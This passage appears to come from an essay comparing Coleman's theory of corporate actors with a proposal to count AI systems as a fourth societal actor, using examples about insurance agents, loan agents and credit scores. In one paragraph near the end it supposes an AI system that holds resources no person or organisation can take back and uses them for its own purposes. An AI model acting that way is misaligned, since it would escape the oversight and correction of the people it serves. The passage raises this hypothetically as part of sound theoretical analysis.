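Agents could shift more power by acting together. If 100,000 policyholders instructed their agents to leave an insurer on the same day unless it paid valid claims faster, the insurer would have to listen, much as an employer has to listen to a union. But whoever coordinates the agents would control a large block of business. The policyholders would have given a usage right to another corporate actor, and they would need some way to take it back.

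### Whether AI systems are a fourth kind of actor

All these measures treat the machine as something that persons or corporate actors control. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) instead proposes counting some AI systems as a fourth societal actor alongside People, the State and Enterprises. The label describes how the systems function in society, and the paper does not claim that AI systems are conscious or should be legal persons.

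Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want checks and balances among four actors, modeled on federalism and the separation of powers. They limit the proposal to liberal democracies with market economies. They count something as an actor if others must arrange their behavior around it, treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. It must also be a distinct entity with identifiable outputs, which excludes markets and cultures.

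Their scheme has two advantages over Coleman's. It separates the state from companies, whereas Coleman treated both as corporate actors. This matters for any remedy because people vote for governments, and governments can require companies to give workers board seats. The scheme also draws attention to effects that nobody chose. If two vendors' loan agents treat 80 applicants differently under identical instructions, someone who looks only at the bank's intentions will miss the cause.

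But Coleman's scheme can explain their main examples. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe a bank that freezes a customer's account in response to a fraud detection program, and they count the program as an actor to which the bank responds. In Coleman's terms, the program performs the duties of a position in the bank, and the bank is the actor that freezes the account. If another company supplied the program, there are two corporate actors. Coleman allows one corporate actor to be the agent of another (see the passage from *Foundations* in *Coleman on the elementary actor*), so his scheme can accommodate long chains of them.

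The functional criterion may also be too broad. American lenders have arranged their business around the FICO credit score for decades. They treat a low score as a reason to refuse a loan, and a borrower can rarely bypass it. But a formula produces the score, and the formula has no money or goals. Even if the score were called an actor, a borrower who wanted the formula changed would still have to persuade Fair Isaac, the company that owns it, or a legislature that can regulate the company.

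Coleman's theory would need a third kind of actor, besides natural persons and corporate actors, if an AI system held resources that no person or organization could take back and used them for its own purposes. The system would have both control and interests, so his equations would need another row for it. A bank's AI loan agent does not meet this condition because the bank can withdraw its access at any time.

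The comparison with the separation of powers raises a further problem. James Madison, defending the American constitution in 1788, expected officials in each branch to resist the others in order to keep their own powers. He wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". A machine without interests has no such ambition. It could block a government or a company only as its instructions and training led it to, so the people who wrote those instructions would hold the power to block.
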